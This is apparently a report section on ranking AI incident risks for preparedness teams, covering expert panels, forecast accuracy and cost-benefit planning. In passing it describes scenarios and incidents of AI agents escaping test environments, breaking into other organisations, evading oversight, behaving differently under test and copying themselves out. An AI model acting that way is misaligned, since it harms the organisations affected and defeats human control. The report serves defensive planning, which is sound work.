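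The footnote and the heading are hard to reconcile. A safety threshold applies to an estimate of how often something will happen, and according to the footnote, the panel's figures are not calibrated to actual frequencies. The heading's conclusion may still be right, because 10% is so far above what most people would accept that the true risk would be alarming even if it were several times lower. But that argument depends on how wrong the experts could be, and the study provides no evidence on that. It also depends on the definition of catastrophe. A 10% chance of a million deaths is a very different finding from a 10% chance of $100 billion in fraud losses spread over five years.

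The researchers also compare their results with forecasting tournaments, where participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the panel's 21.5%. But one of the tournaments counted only events that killed more than 800 million people, while the Delphi study's threshold was 1 million. If likelihood falls sixfold with each tenfold increase in size, as assumed earlier for agent break-ins, an event 800 times larger would be about 180 times rarer. That would reduce the panel's estimate to 0.12%, which is within the tournaments' range.

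That calculation applies a slope from cyber insurance claims to deaths, so it is very rough. It also assumes that the panel was thinking about deaths, although its definition included money and political harm. It does show that the conflict between the tournaments and the panel is less clear than it looks from the raw percentages. The tournaments don't support the panel's ranking either, because this comparison covers only the overall level of risk, not the order of the 24 risks.

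Saeri and colleagues add that their estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is a loose check, because an estimate of 10% would pass if the platform's estimate were anywhere from 1% to 100%. The highest and lowest of the top five differ by only a factor of 1.7.

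The main limitation the researchers acknowledge is that they chose specialists, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, because comparing 24 technical risks requires knowledge that general forecasters lack. This is a reasonable choice for a study of priorities. Specialists could rank the risks in roughly the right order even if all their probabilities were too high, though the study cannot show that their ranking was right.

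Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the study on a discussion forum, where a commenter, Vasco Grilo, raised a more basic problem. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. If the answer is "not much", he suggested, AI may simply have become associated with existing risks because people now use it everywhere.

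Some experts had the same doubt. One asked whether to report total harm or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by 2030 would be 20% without AI and is 22% with it. An expert could answer 22%, because attackers will certainly use AI, or 2%, because that is what AI adds. Grilo's objection is strongest for old problems such as fraud, misinformation and environmental damage, and weakest for misalignment, which can't happen without AI.

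The total is often more useful to a response team, while someone deciding whether to regulate AI needs the difference. A survey should ask for one or the other, preferably both.

### Questions the panel didn't answer

The panel didn't rate visibility. The experts scored how vulnerable seven groups and 14 industries were to each risk, meaning how exposed each was and how badly it would suffer. A hospital can be highly vulnerable to a faulty diagnostic system whether staff notice the fault within an hour or after three years. A team using these results has to make its own judgements about detection, attribution and public attention.

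The vulnerability scores are still useful for deciding whom to involve in a plan. Experts considered AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed industries. They agreed more on extreme cases than on moderate ones, meeting the study's definition of consensus 81% of the time when the median rating of a group's vulnerability to a risk was "extremely vulnerable" and 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable".

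The panel also didn't estimate how much a response plan would help. The closest it came was the scenario with mitigations, in which the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by 58% for competitive dynamics (from 16.6% to 7%) and by 39% for power centralization (from 18% to 11%). But experts may have imagined safety rules, better monitoring or emergency exercises, and they weren't asked which. Saeri and colleagues say they can't tell whether a larger drop means a risk is easier to reduce or just that it started higher.

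A preparedness team could get the missing information by asking a smaller panel about a shorter list of specific events. Each person would rate every event, estimate the chance that someone notices it within a day, and estimate the damage with and without a particular plan. Four questions about each of 12 events would require 48 answers per person, fewer than the 80 that each Delphi panelist gave just to rate the severity of eight risks in two scenarios.

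## How accurate earlier forecasts and risk registers have been

The accuracy of earlier forecasts is the obvious guide to how far a team should trust the probabilities it collects from a panel. Researchers have graded a fair number of forecasts about what AI systems would be able to do, but hardly anyone has forecast AI incidents in a way that can be graded. Governments and scientists have kept lists of pandemic and wildlife threats for long enough to compare them with what happened. These records are best judged separately, because a panel that predicts test scores well may still know little about security breaches.

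### Forecasts of AI capability

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) made forecasts on 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known.

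Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The experts had given probabilities of 21% to 44% to the scores that language models reached on three tests, and the superforecasters had given 7% to 20%. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. These four errors probably share a cause, since one burst of progress in language models would raise all the scores, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be.

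The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed much more expensive than they expected. Since they did not underestimate every new technology, a planner cannot correct a panel's forecasts by raising every estimate.

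Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group did better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. A team that asks its panel how many agent break-ins to expect next year should therefore also project the trend from recent years, and ask the panel for reasons if its answer is far from that projection.

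The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Anyone who forecasts that rare AI incidents won't occur will score well for the same reason. Forecasters are often graded with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for an event, 0 for none), where lower is better. If every class on a list has a 5% chance of an event each year, someone who always says 5% can expect a score of 0.0475, and someone who always says 0% can expect 0.05. Only the first would ever recommend writing a plan, but it would take a very long record to tell them apart by their scores.

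In late 2025, the institute also asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

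The direction of that error is clearer than its size. A reader commented below the article that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the forecast for 2026 was about two. The best earlier models had solved one each and three in total. A few extra correct answers were therefore enough to reach the score about five years earlier than forecast.

Forecasters who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, recruited mainly through the newsletter and social media posts of the website AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group already leaned towards expecting fast progress.

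| Benchmark | Starting score, including OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

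The first two forecasts were almost exact. The survey's organisers added the o3 scores a few weeks after it opened, so some respondents had a better starting point than others. The largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents had assumed that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. Cybench is the closest of the five benchmarks to agent break-ins, so a planner should probably give that error more weight than the two accurate forecasts.

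One well-known forecast, *AI 2027*, erred the other way. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the dates were similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so it is fair to grade the story as a forecast, at least as Kokotajlo's.

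The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress across all categories ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. It graded each result by speed, so a ten-point rise in a score that was predicted to take six months but took nine would count as 67%. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the best actual score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted.

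The 65% depends on choices the graders made about their own work. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, so the graders averaged by category to stop those seven from dominating the result. A plain average over the 15 gives 75%. On METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, progress ran at 66% of the pace on the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Progress ran at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model.

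An error of this size and direction does little harm to preparedness. At 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, something forecast to happen in 12 months takes about 18, so a team that believed the forecast would have its plan ready six months early. Relying on the median expert's forecast for the programming test would have made the team about five years late.

The *AI 2027* forecasters moved towards slower timelines during 2025 and back towards faster ones in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, whose own forecasters thought in 2025 that the scenario was too fast. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project that follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the 2026 revision.

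### Why accuracy about capability may not carry over

The clearest evidence comes from biology, where forecasters made opposite errors on closely related questions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how 13 possible AI capabilities would change that chance. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

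Most participants did not expect AI to match such a team until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the same test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

Taken literally, the specialists' answers then imply a yearly risk of 1.5% instead of 0.3%, which would move the class up a band on the UK scale. But a specialist could also conclude that the test was easier for AI than it had looked, and that passing it means less.

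A randomised trial supports the second reading. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the language models of summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome.

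The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would complete all three tasks. In the trial, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI. That is about four people and five, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the 95% interval for the group with AI is about 1% to 13%, and even its upper end is less than half the median forecast. The median virologist predicted 40% and the median superforecaster 16%, although Parry and colleagues warn that the comparison between these two groups of forecasters is noisy.

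Forecasters expected AI to succeed on a written test at least five years later than it did, but they overestimated the practical help it would give in a trial on almost the same subject by a factor of five. Learning that they had underestimated AI on the test would probably have made their forecasts of the trial worse.

Capability is only one of the steps that lead to an incident. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI can give a certain kind of help, a 5% chance that a group with the means to use it tries, and a 10% chance that the attempt then succeeds. The chance of an incident is the product of the three, or 0.4%. An expert who put the capability at 40% would be wrong by a factor of two, while one who misjudged the chance of an attempt could be wrong by a factor of ten. Forecasters can use benchmarks to correct the first error within months, but nobody publishes a comparable measure of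 how likely an attempt is.

The forecasters in the trial's survey seem to have reasoned in a similar way. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, they increased their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the real result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

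Short-term accuracy is also no guide to whose view of the larger risks to trust. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about catastrophes later in the century. A team therefore has little reason to expect better estimates of rare incidents if it gives extra weight to the forecasters who best predict benchmark results.

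### Forecasts of AI incidents

Very few people have made forecasts of AI incidents that could be graded. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 predictions self-graded since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most are about research, companies and chips. Only two concern an incident or misuse, and both were graded as partial hits.

The State of AI Report predicted in 2023 that regulators or others would investigate a company making AI-generated media over misuse in the 2024 US election. A year later, it graded this prediction "Not yet, but there's still time", which a stricter grader would call a miss. In 2025, it predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or agents would lead to the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. AI risks did reach the UN Security Council in September 2026, but the graders could not establish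 that an attack had prompted an emergency debate. Neither prediction included a probability, so they cannot be used to check calibration.

The 2025 survey did collect probabilities. Its organisers wanted to cover AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, but they asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

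The Brier score for those three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the group, and a company raising a rating doesn't mean an incident has occurred. Epoch AI treats the biological rating as a sign that forecasters underestimated how much AI would help non-experts. The Active Site trial found no such help from slightly older models. Both could be right, since newer models may be more useful in a laboratory, and a company may raise a rating as a precaution.

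By a fair count, these two collections therefore contain five graded forecasts on AI incidents: two loosely worded predictions and three ratings. None of them covers how many people an event would kill, how much money it would cost or how many organisations an agent would break into. The model that forecasts entries in the AI Incident Database comes closer, but it predicts reports rather than harm.

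*AI 2027* made one prediction about incidents in 2025. By the end of the year, AI systems in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The AI Futures Project names a possible counterexample, the "MechaHitler" episode involving xAI's chatbot Grok. The prediction excluded behaviour that a user had provoked, and Grok's was partly provoked, so the project did not decide whether the prediction was correct.

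Other warnings are too vague to be proved wrong. Wasil and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. Even if no attack happens, the statement may have been true, because "could enable" describes a capability. Grading it would require a stated amount of damage, a date and a probability.

The 2025 survey also asked respondents to forecast the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4%. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number. The error is still a reason for caution about AI specialists' estimates of how much attention an incident will get, although the question closed before the break-ins of 2026.

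Three of the State of AI Report's nine predictions for 2027 concern incidents, and their outcomes will provide more evidence of how accurate such forecasts are. The report predicts that a leading model's complete weights will be stolen in an AI-led cyberattack, that an agent will copy itself out of its environment and keep running after the original is shut down, and that a US regulator or exchange will blame an abnormal stock movement on AI agents trading for ordinary investors.

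### What earlier lists contained

The agent break-ins of 2026 are a rough test of earlier forecasts and risk registers. People can easily read a prediction into an old text after the event, so the table uses only wording and ratings from before 2026.

| Source | Date | Closest entry | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's risk ratings | End of 2024 | Cybersecurity; model autonomy | Both "low", below biological and other weapons risks and persuasion ("medium") |
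| Wasil and colleagues | 2024 | A model that may hack its way out of its developer's systems | One of three scenarios, unranked |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | A model whose training makes it "a good hacker" | A step in a story, unranked |
| Somani and colleagues | July 2025 | An autonomous system that evades human oversight | The report's only subject, so unranked |
| UK National Risk Register | 2025 | AI as a chronic risk | Outside the acute risks; loss of control in a separate register |
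| State of AI Report | 2025 | A cyberattack driven by agents or deepfakes | One of ten predictions, unranked |

The scenario by Wasil and colleagues comes closest. In it, tests reveal that a model can find new weaknesses in the software that contains it. The developer's safety staff fear that it will soon "hack its way out of the company's secure research space" and copy itself to a distant data centre. This describes an agent getting out of its developer's systems well, but the danger in the scenario is that nobody could then control the model. In 2026, the agents harmed other organisations whose computers they entered.

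The 2026 break-ins started during tests, but none of the entries describes an agent that attacks an outside organisation while being tested. In the 2024 and 2025 texts, tests are mainly a way to find out about danger. Somani and colleagues, for example, warn that tests may miss something because models may behave differently in them than in use. The MIT taxonomy, which the Delphi panel rated in late 2025, had no separate category for an attack during testing either.

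Whether the lists succeeded depends on how broadly each class is defined. Several included "loss of control", which a generous grader could count as a hit, but a strict grader would count a miss because none listed "an agent breaks into another company during a security test". Nobody can settle this fairly afterwards, so teams have good reason to write down now what would count as an event in each class.

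The lists provide almost no evidence about ranking, because nearly all of them were unranked. The exception is OpenAI's set of ratings, which put the two areas most relevant to the break-ins at the lowest level. Those ratings described the models of the time and may well have been correct, but it would have been a mistake to use them to decide what to prepare for 18 months later.

*AI 2027 Tracker* claims that risks are arriving before the capabilities expected to produce them. Its main example is Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, about a year before a model does so in *AI 2027*. If the pattern holds, a team that takes its dates from capability forecasts will prepare too late.

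The evidence for any contrast between risks and capabilities is thin, because the tracker marks only three of the 53 predictions as ahead of schedule and four as behind. One person approves every verdict. The best example of a risk that came early, finding software flaws, also counts as a capability that came early.

### How lists of other hazards turned out

The British government had ranked pandemics high for years before Covid-19. In its 2017 National Risk Register, it estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in the UK. It listed new infectious diseases separately and estimated that they could kill up to 100. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, has killed more than 200,000 people there.

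The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was written for influenza. It dealt mostly with consequences, such as large numbers of deaths, and included too little on stopping the virus from spreading. The Inquiry also criticised the reliance on a single reasonable worst-case scenario and recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios.

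The ranking was arguably a success, since a pandemic was near the top and one came, but the description of the class failed. The officials who ran the assessment tried to avoid listing several scenarios with similar consequences, and could leave out a risk because it resembled a more likely one. That keeps a list short, but it is safe only if the same plan would work for both risks. An AI team could make the same mistake by using a single scenario, a model that copies itself around the world, to represent every loss of control. A plan for finding copies on rented servers would have helped little in July 2026, when the laboratory first needed to recognise its own agents and stop its own test.

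Conservation scientists have reviewed their lists more systematically. Sutherland's group chose 15 topics in its first global horizon scan, in 2009, and assessed them about ten years later. Microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors stood out as having the greatest effects. Three in 15 is a respectable result for a scan that looks for little-known issues, and identifying microplastics alone might justify the effort.

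This is not an accuracy rate, though, because the panel gave no probabilities and a review that starts from the chosen topics cannot show how the rejected ones turned out. If three of every 15 rejected candidates had also become important, the scoring would have done no better than picking topics at random. An AI team can make this check possible with very little effort by keeping its rejected candidates and their scores, then reviewing them alongside the chosen ones in a few years.

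### How slowly a record builds up

Suppose a team instead waits for its own record, counted in class-years. A class-year is one incident class watched for one year. If a class has a yearly chance *p* of an event and the class-years are independent, the chance of *n* quiet class-years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose two experts disagree about a set of similar incident classes, and one gives each class a 2% chance of an incident per year while the other gives it 10%. A quiet class-year, meaning one class going one year without an incident, is 0.98 / 0.90, or 1.089, times as likely if the first expert is right. It takes about 36 quiet class-years to favour that expert by 20 to 1, because 1.089ⁿ must reach 20. For rarer events, with estimates of 0.1% and 1%, reaching the same ratio takes about 331 quiet class-years, because each one favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.009.

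| Competing estimates | Quiet class-years needed | With 12 independent classes | If people notice one event in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 10% | 36 | 3 years | about 15 years |
| 0.1% or 1% | 331 | 28 years | about 139 years |

In the last column, the choice between 2% and 10% becomes a choice between 0.4% and 2% for events that people would see.

Even a three-year wait is optimistic for 12 classes of AI incident. Many of the classes depend on the same few companies' models, so a safe year for one is often safe for the others. If the 12 classes behave like four independent ones, the wait becomes nine years, and by then the early records would describe different technology from what is in use.

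Even if the true chance is 2% per class-year, the team has only a 48% chance of getting through 36 class-years without an event. A single event would favour the expert who said 10% by five to one, and the team would need about 19 more quiet class-years to cancel that out.

Years without incidents don't help to show which of two classes is more likely. Suppose one expert gives agent break-ins a 10% chance per year and model theft 2%, while another reverses the figures. A year with neither event is equally likely under both forecasts, so only events can show which expert is right. If the first expert is right, it takes 25 years on average for break-ins to lead thefts by two events, a lead that would favour the correct order by about 30 to 1. A team can therefore learn that its probabilities were too high long before it learns whether its ranking was right.

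### What near misses could add

Near misses are more common than incidents, so they provide evidence faster. Suppose 20 agents find a hole in a test environment for every one that does serious damage outside. A class with about a 10% yearly chance of an incident should then produce an average of two near misses a year, and a class with a 2% chance should produce 0.4. Less than two class-years without a near miss would favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, whereas counting only incidents would take 36 class-years.

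Test records can also include the number of times nothing went wrong, which news reports rarely do. Anthropic's review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If the six were independent, the 95% interval would run from about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000. The real uncertainty is wider because the six runs came from only three incidents, but most classes of incident lack even a rough rate per run.

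The figure of 20 near misses per incident is the weak point. Nobody knows the true ratio for AI agents, and it could change with each new model, since a more capable agent may break in through more of the security holes it finds. The ratio will also differ between classes. If faulty updates produce 200 near misses for each serious failure and agents produce 20, a team that ranks classes by near misses will rank updates too high. Near-miss counts are safest to use for tracking one class over time and for measuring the early steps in an event tree.

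Counts of near misses, like counts of incidents, rise when people look harder, so each report should state how many runs the laboratory checked and how closely. If a regulator punished high counts, laboratories would mostly respond by monitoring less.

Near misses would also let a team test its forecasters on events closer to incidents than benchmark results are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead and systematically tracking who was accurate. A preparedness team could add questions such as how many laboratories will report an agent leaving its test environment before next July, or how many hours the victims will take to notice. Ten such questions a year would give the team 30 graded answers in three years, the time 12 independent incident classes would need to accumulate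 36 class-years without an incident.

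## From a ranking to preparations

A team with a ranked list still has to decide what to spend money on. For that, it needs the net value of each preparation:

net value a year = likelihood × damage the preparation would avoid − yearly cost

If a preparation helps with several incident classes, its benefit for each one counts. Its drawbacks include the staff time and exercises it requires, and any harm from using it by mistake, such as shutting down a service that hospitals rely on.

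The table compares plans for two invented classes.

| | AI control failure in the power grid | Forged emergency alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance a year | 4% | 25% |
| Damage from one event | $5bn | $80m |
| Expected damage a year | $200m | $20m |
| Share of damage a plan avoids | 3% | 50% |
| Saving a year | $6m | $10m |
| Cost a year | $5m | $1m |
| Net value a year | $1m | $9m |

The expected damage from forged alerts is a tenth of that from a grid failure, but the plan for forged alerts has nine times the net value. The grid plan prevents little additional damage because electricity companies already have blackout plans that they would follow whatever the cause. A preparation should get credit only for preventing damage that responders would not have prevented without it. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) check for this by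 asking whether a competent government could improvise a measure during the crisis.

Teams tend to guess what share of the damage a plan would avoid, and they probably guess too high. RAND's *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* describes a way to measure how reliably a response would work, using examples such as a chlorine gas release, and an attempt to extract data from reports on past incidents. A team can do a simple version of this for a plan to stop an escaped agent. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the laboratory's phone number is current, an 80% chance that somebody answers at night, a 70% chance that this person is allowed to stop a test, and an 80% chance that stopping it works in time. If each figure assumes the earlier steps succeeded, the whole plan works 43% of the time. A plan that would avoid 60% of the damage if every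 step worked would then avoid about 26% on average. Letting the night staff stop tests would be an inexpensive way to raise that figure.

### Using an order that is only partly supported

The six invented classes compared earlier fell into three tiers, with the biological attack, the infrastructure attack and unnoticed faults at the top. A team could give each top-tier class a full plan and a yearly exercise, each middle-tier class a two-page procedure, and each bottom-tier class a named contact. Within a tier, the team can start with the plan that is quickest to write, because it has no evidence that another class should come first. A cheap plan for a bottom-tier class can still be worth funding if its net value is high.

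Rare but extremely damaging classes of incident need separate treatment. The biological attack ranked anywhere from first to fifth depending on its assumed likelihood, so a team that followed the ranking closely might fund a plan for it one year and cancel the plan the next. The team could instead reserve 20% of its budget for classes with a plausible route to extreme damage, and compare those classes only with each other.

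The team can work out what the reserve costs. Suppose it has $10 million a year, and ordinary plans avoid $5 of damage for each dollar spent. Reserving $2 million then gives up $10 million of avoided damage. If the reserved plan would avoid 1% of a $1 trillion loss, the reserve breaks even when the likelihood of that loss is 0.1% a year. The experts then only have to agree on whether the likelihood is above or below 0.1%. If they think it is below, the team can still keep the reserve as a precaution, knowing roughly what it costs.

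A team only needs to look closely at the order of the classes near the cutoff for what it can afford. If it can afford four of twelve similarly priced plans, it doesn't matter which of the first three is best or which of the last three is worst. Suppose the fourth and fifth plans have a 40% chance of being in the wrong order, and choosing the wrong one would lose $5 million on average. Even a study that settled their order perfectly would be worth only $2 million.

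### Four preparations and six classes

The next table uses the same six classes to compare four preparations:

- a contact line, which lets responders reach somebody at each large AI developer at any hour
- retained logs, which developers and large users keep so that investigators can see what a system did
- authority to restrict a service, which lets officials order a provider to cut off a model or some of its functions
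- manual fallback, which means that hospitals, banks and utilities keep the staff, forms and practice to work without AI

Each cell shows the invented yearly saving, with the share of expected damage avoided in brackets.

| Incident class | Contact line | Retained logs | Authority to restrict | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 0 | $30m (1%) | $90m (3%) | 0 |
| Infrastructure attack | $15m (1%) | $30m (2%) | $15m (1%) | $450m (30%) |
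| Unnoticed faults | 0 | $100m (10%) | 0 | $50m (5%) |
| Model failure | $30m (5%) | $12m (2%) | $6m (1%) | $240m (40%) |
| Fraud | 0 | $9m (2%) | $9m (2%) | 0 |
| Agent exceeding its authorisation | $8m (20%) | $4m (10%) | $4m (10%) | $4m (10%) |
| Total saving | $53m | $185m | $124m | $744m |
| Yearly cost | $1m | $15m | $50m | $200m |
| Saving without the class that contributes most | $23m | $85m | $34m | $294m |
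| Saving if every likelihood is a third as high | $18m | $62m | $41m | $248m |

On the central estimates, all four preparations are worth buying. The contact line, the logs and the manual fallback also pass each of the two tests at the bottom of the table, so a team can choose them without deciding whether a biological attack ranks above an infrastructure attack. The contact line and the logs would still pass with the two tests combined, but the fallback would not, because its saving would drop to $98 million, about half its cost.

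Whether the authority to restrict a service is worth its cost depends on how likely a biological attack is. Without that class of incident, the authority costs $50 million and saves $34 million. It breaks even if the chance of an attack is about 0.05% a year, so the team only has to judge whether the chance is higher than that, instead of putting 15 pairs of classes in order.

The harm from using that authority is also hard to estimate, because many people may depend on a service that officials cut off. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports that recent US restrictions led a committee of British MPs to warn that a foreign power could remove access to key technologies. Manual fallback would help whether the order came from the country's own government or from another one.

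The team cannot simply add the savings in different columns. A call to a developer achieves little if the developer has deleted the logs, so buying both developer contacts and log retention may save more than their totals suggest. The fallback and the authority to restrict may together save less than their totals suggest, because a hospital that can already work on paper has less damage left to avoid. The team should therefore recalculate the remaining savings after each purchase.

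### Planning without a ranking

All-hazards planning prepares for what most emergencies have in common, such as warning the public, deciding who is in charge and keeping communications working. The US system that Wasil and colleagues describe has 32 core capabilities, which cover stages from prevention to recovery. MITRE (2025), a US research organisation, studied how the Federal Emergency Management Agency's frameworks for natural disasters might be adapted to disruptions in transport, including technology outages. An AI team needs few resources for this approach because it can join exercises that other people already run. But the staff of a general emergency centre may lack AI-specific knowledge, such as who can cancel an AI agent's passwords.

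Capability-based planning starts with what responders must be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. They listed 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. They chose the scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, looking for examples of every combination of three features. For cyber threats, the features were whether anyone intended the harm, whether a few people or many had access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. A less varied set of scenarios can skew the list of capabilities, as happened with an older US set of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

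For each capability in each scenario, raters first answer yes or no to whether it is relevant, whether a government could improvise it, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, while a worst-case rule counts only those that are indispensable in scenarios that threaten human survival.

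In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system met it in 32%. These results are tentative because the researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Completing the grid would take 27,300 answers if three raters answered all five questions for each of its 1,820 cells.

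The pilot also points to a problem with valuing preparations one at a time. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. A government that bought only the six with the highest individual value might get almost no benefit in such a scenario.

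Mengesha and colleagues argue that it is easier for governments to work out what a response requires than to compare the likelihoods of unprecedented events. This is persuasive for cheap measures such as naming a lead agency, but less so for expensive ones, because someone still has to judge whether the event is likely enough to justify the cost. They also acknowledge that leaving out likelihoods gives every scenario equal weight, so the mix of scenarios affects the result. For example, a set with eight scenarios about loss of control and none about fraud gives fraud no weight.

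Robust decision making compares possible plans across many futures, often hundreds, to find those that do acceptably in most of them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends it where people can't agree on probabilities. One version measures regret, the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved in the same future. The table applies this measure to the authority to restrict a service.

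| Chance of a biological attack a year | Net value of the authority | Regret from buying it | Regret from not buying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | −$7m | $7m | 0 |
| 0.3% | $74m | 0 | $74m |
| 3% | $884m | 0 | $884m |

The team will regret at most $7 million a year if it buys the authority, but could regret $884 million if it doesn't. A team that wants to limit its worst regret should therefore buy it, even if nobody knows which future is most likely.

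This method's weakness is that its answer can depend on which futures are included. If the authority cost $130 million a year instead of $50 million, it would lose money in the first two futures, and only the 3% future would justify it. Anyone who can add a bad enough future to the list can justify almost any measure, so each future needs as much scrutiny as a probability would. A large model with hundreds of futures also requires specialist staff, which a small team may not have.

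### What a general plan misses

Critics of these broader approaches can object that some of the most valuable measures work against only one class. The four preparations together avoid at most 4% of the damage from a biological attack, or $120 million a year. If faster vaccine development avoided 20%, it would save $600 million a year, but a team that bought only measures that help with many classes would not consider it.

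The UK Government's Biological Security Strategy includes several measures of this kind. The government aims to be able to scale up the development of vaccines and treatments within 100 days, to be able to clean up a contaminated area, and to have tested response plans for a range of biological threats. In a report on progress to July 2026, it says it has opened a Moderna vaccine factory, started a "Biothreats Radar" that provides real-time data on biological incidents, and tested new ways to look for pathogens in patients and wastewater.

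These measures are the same whether or not the attacker used AI, so an AI team can leave them to health officials and concentrate on what those officials are likely to lack, such as a quick way to get a chatbot provider's records. For each class in the top tier, the team can ask what would still be missing if the general plan worked perfectly. For unnoticed faults, this might be a way to find and correct thousands of past decisions.

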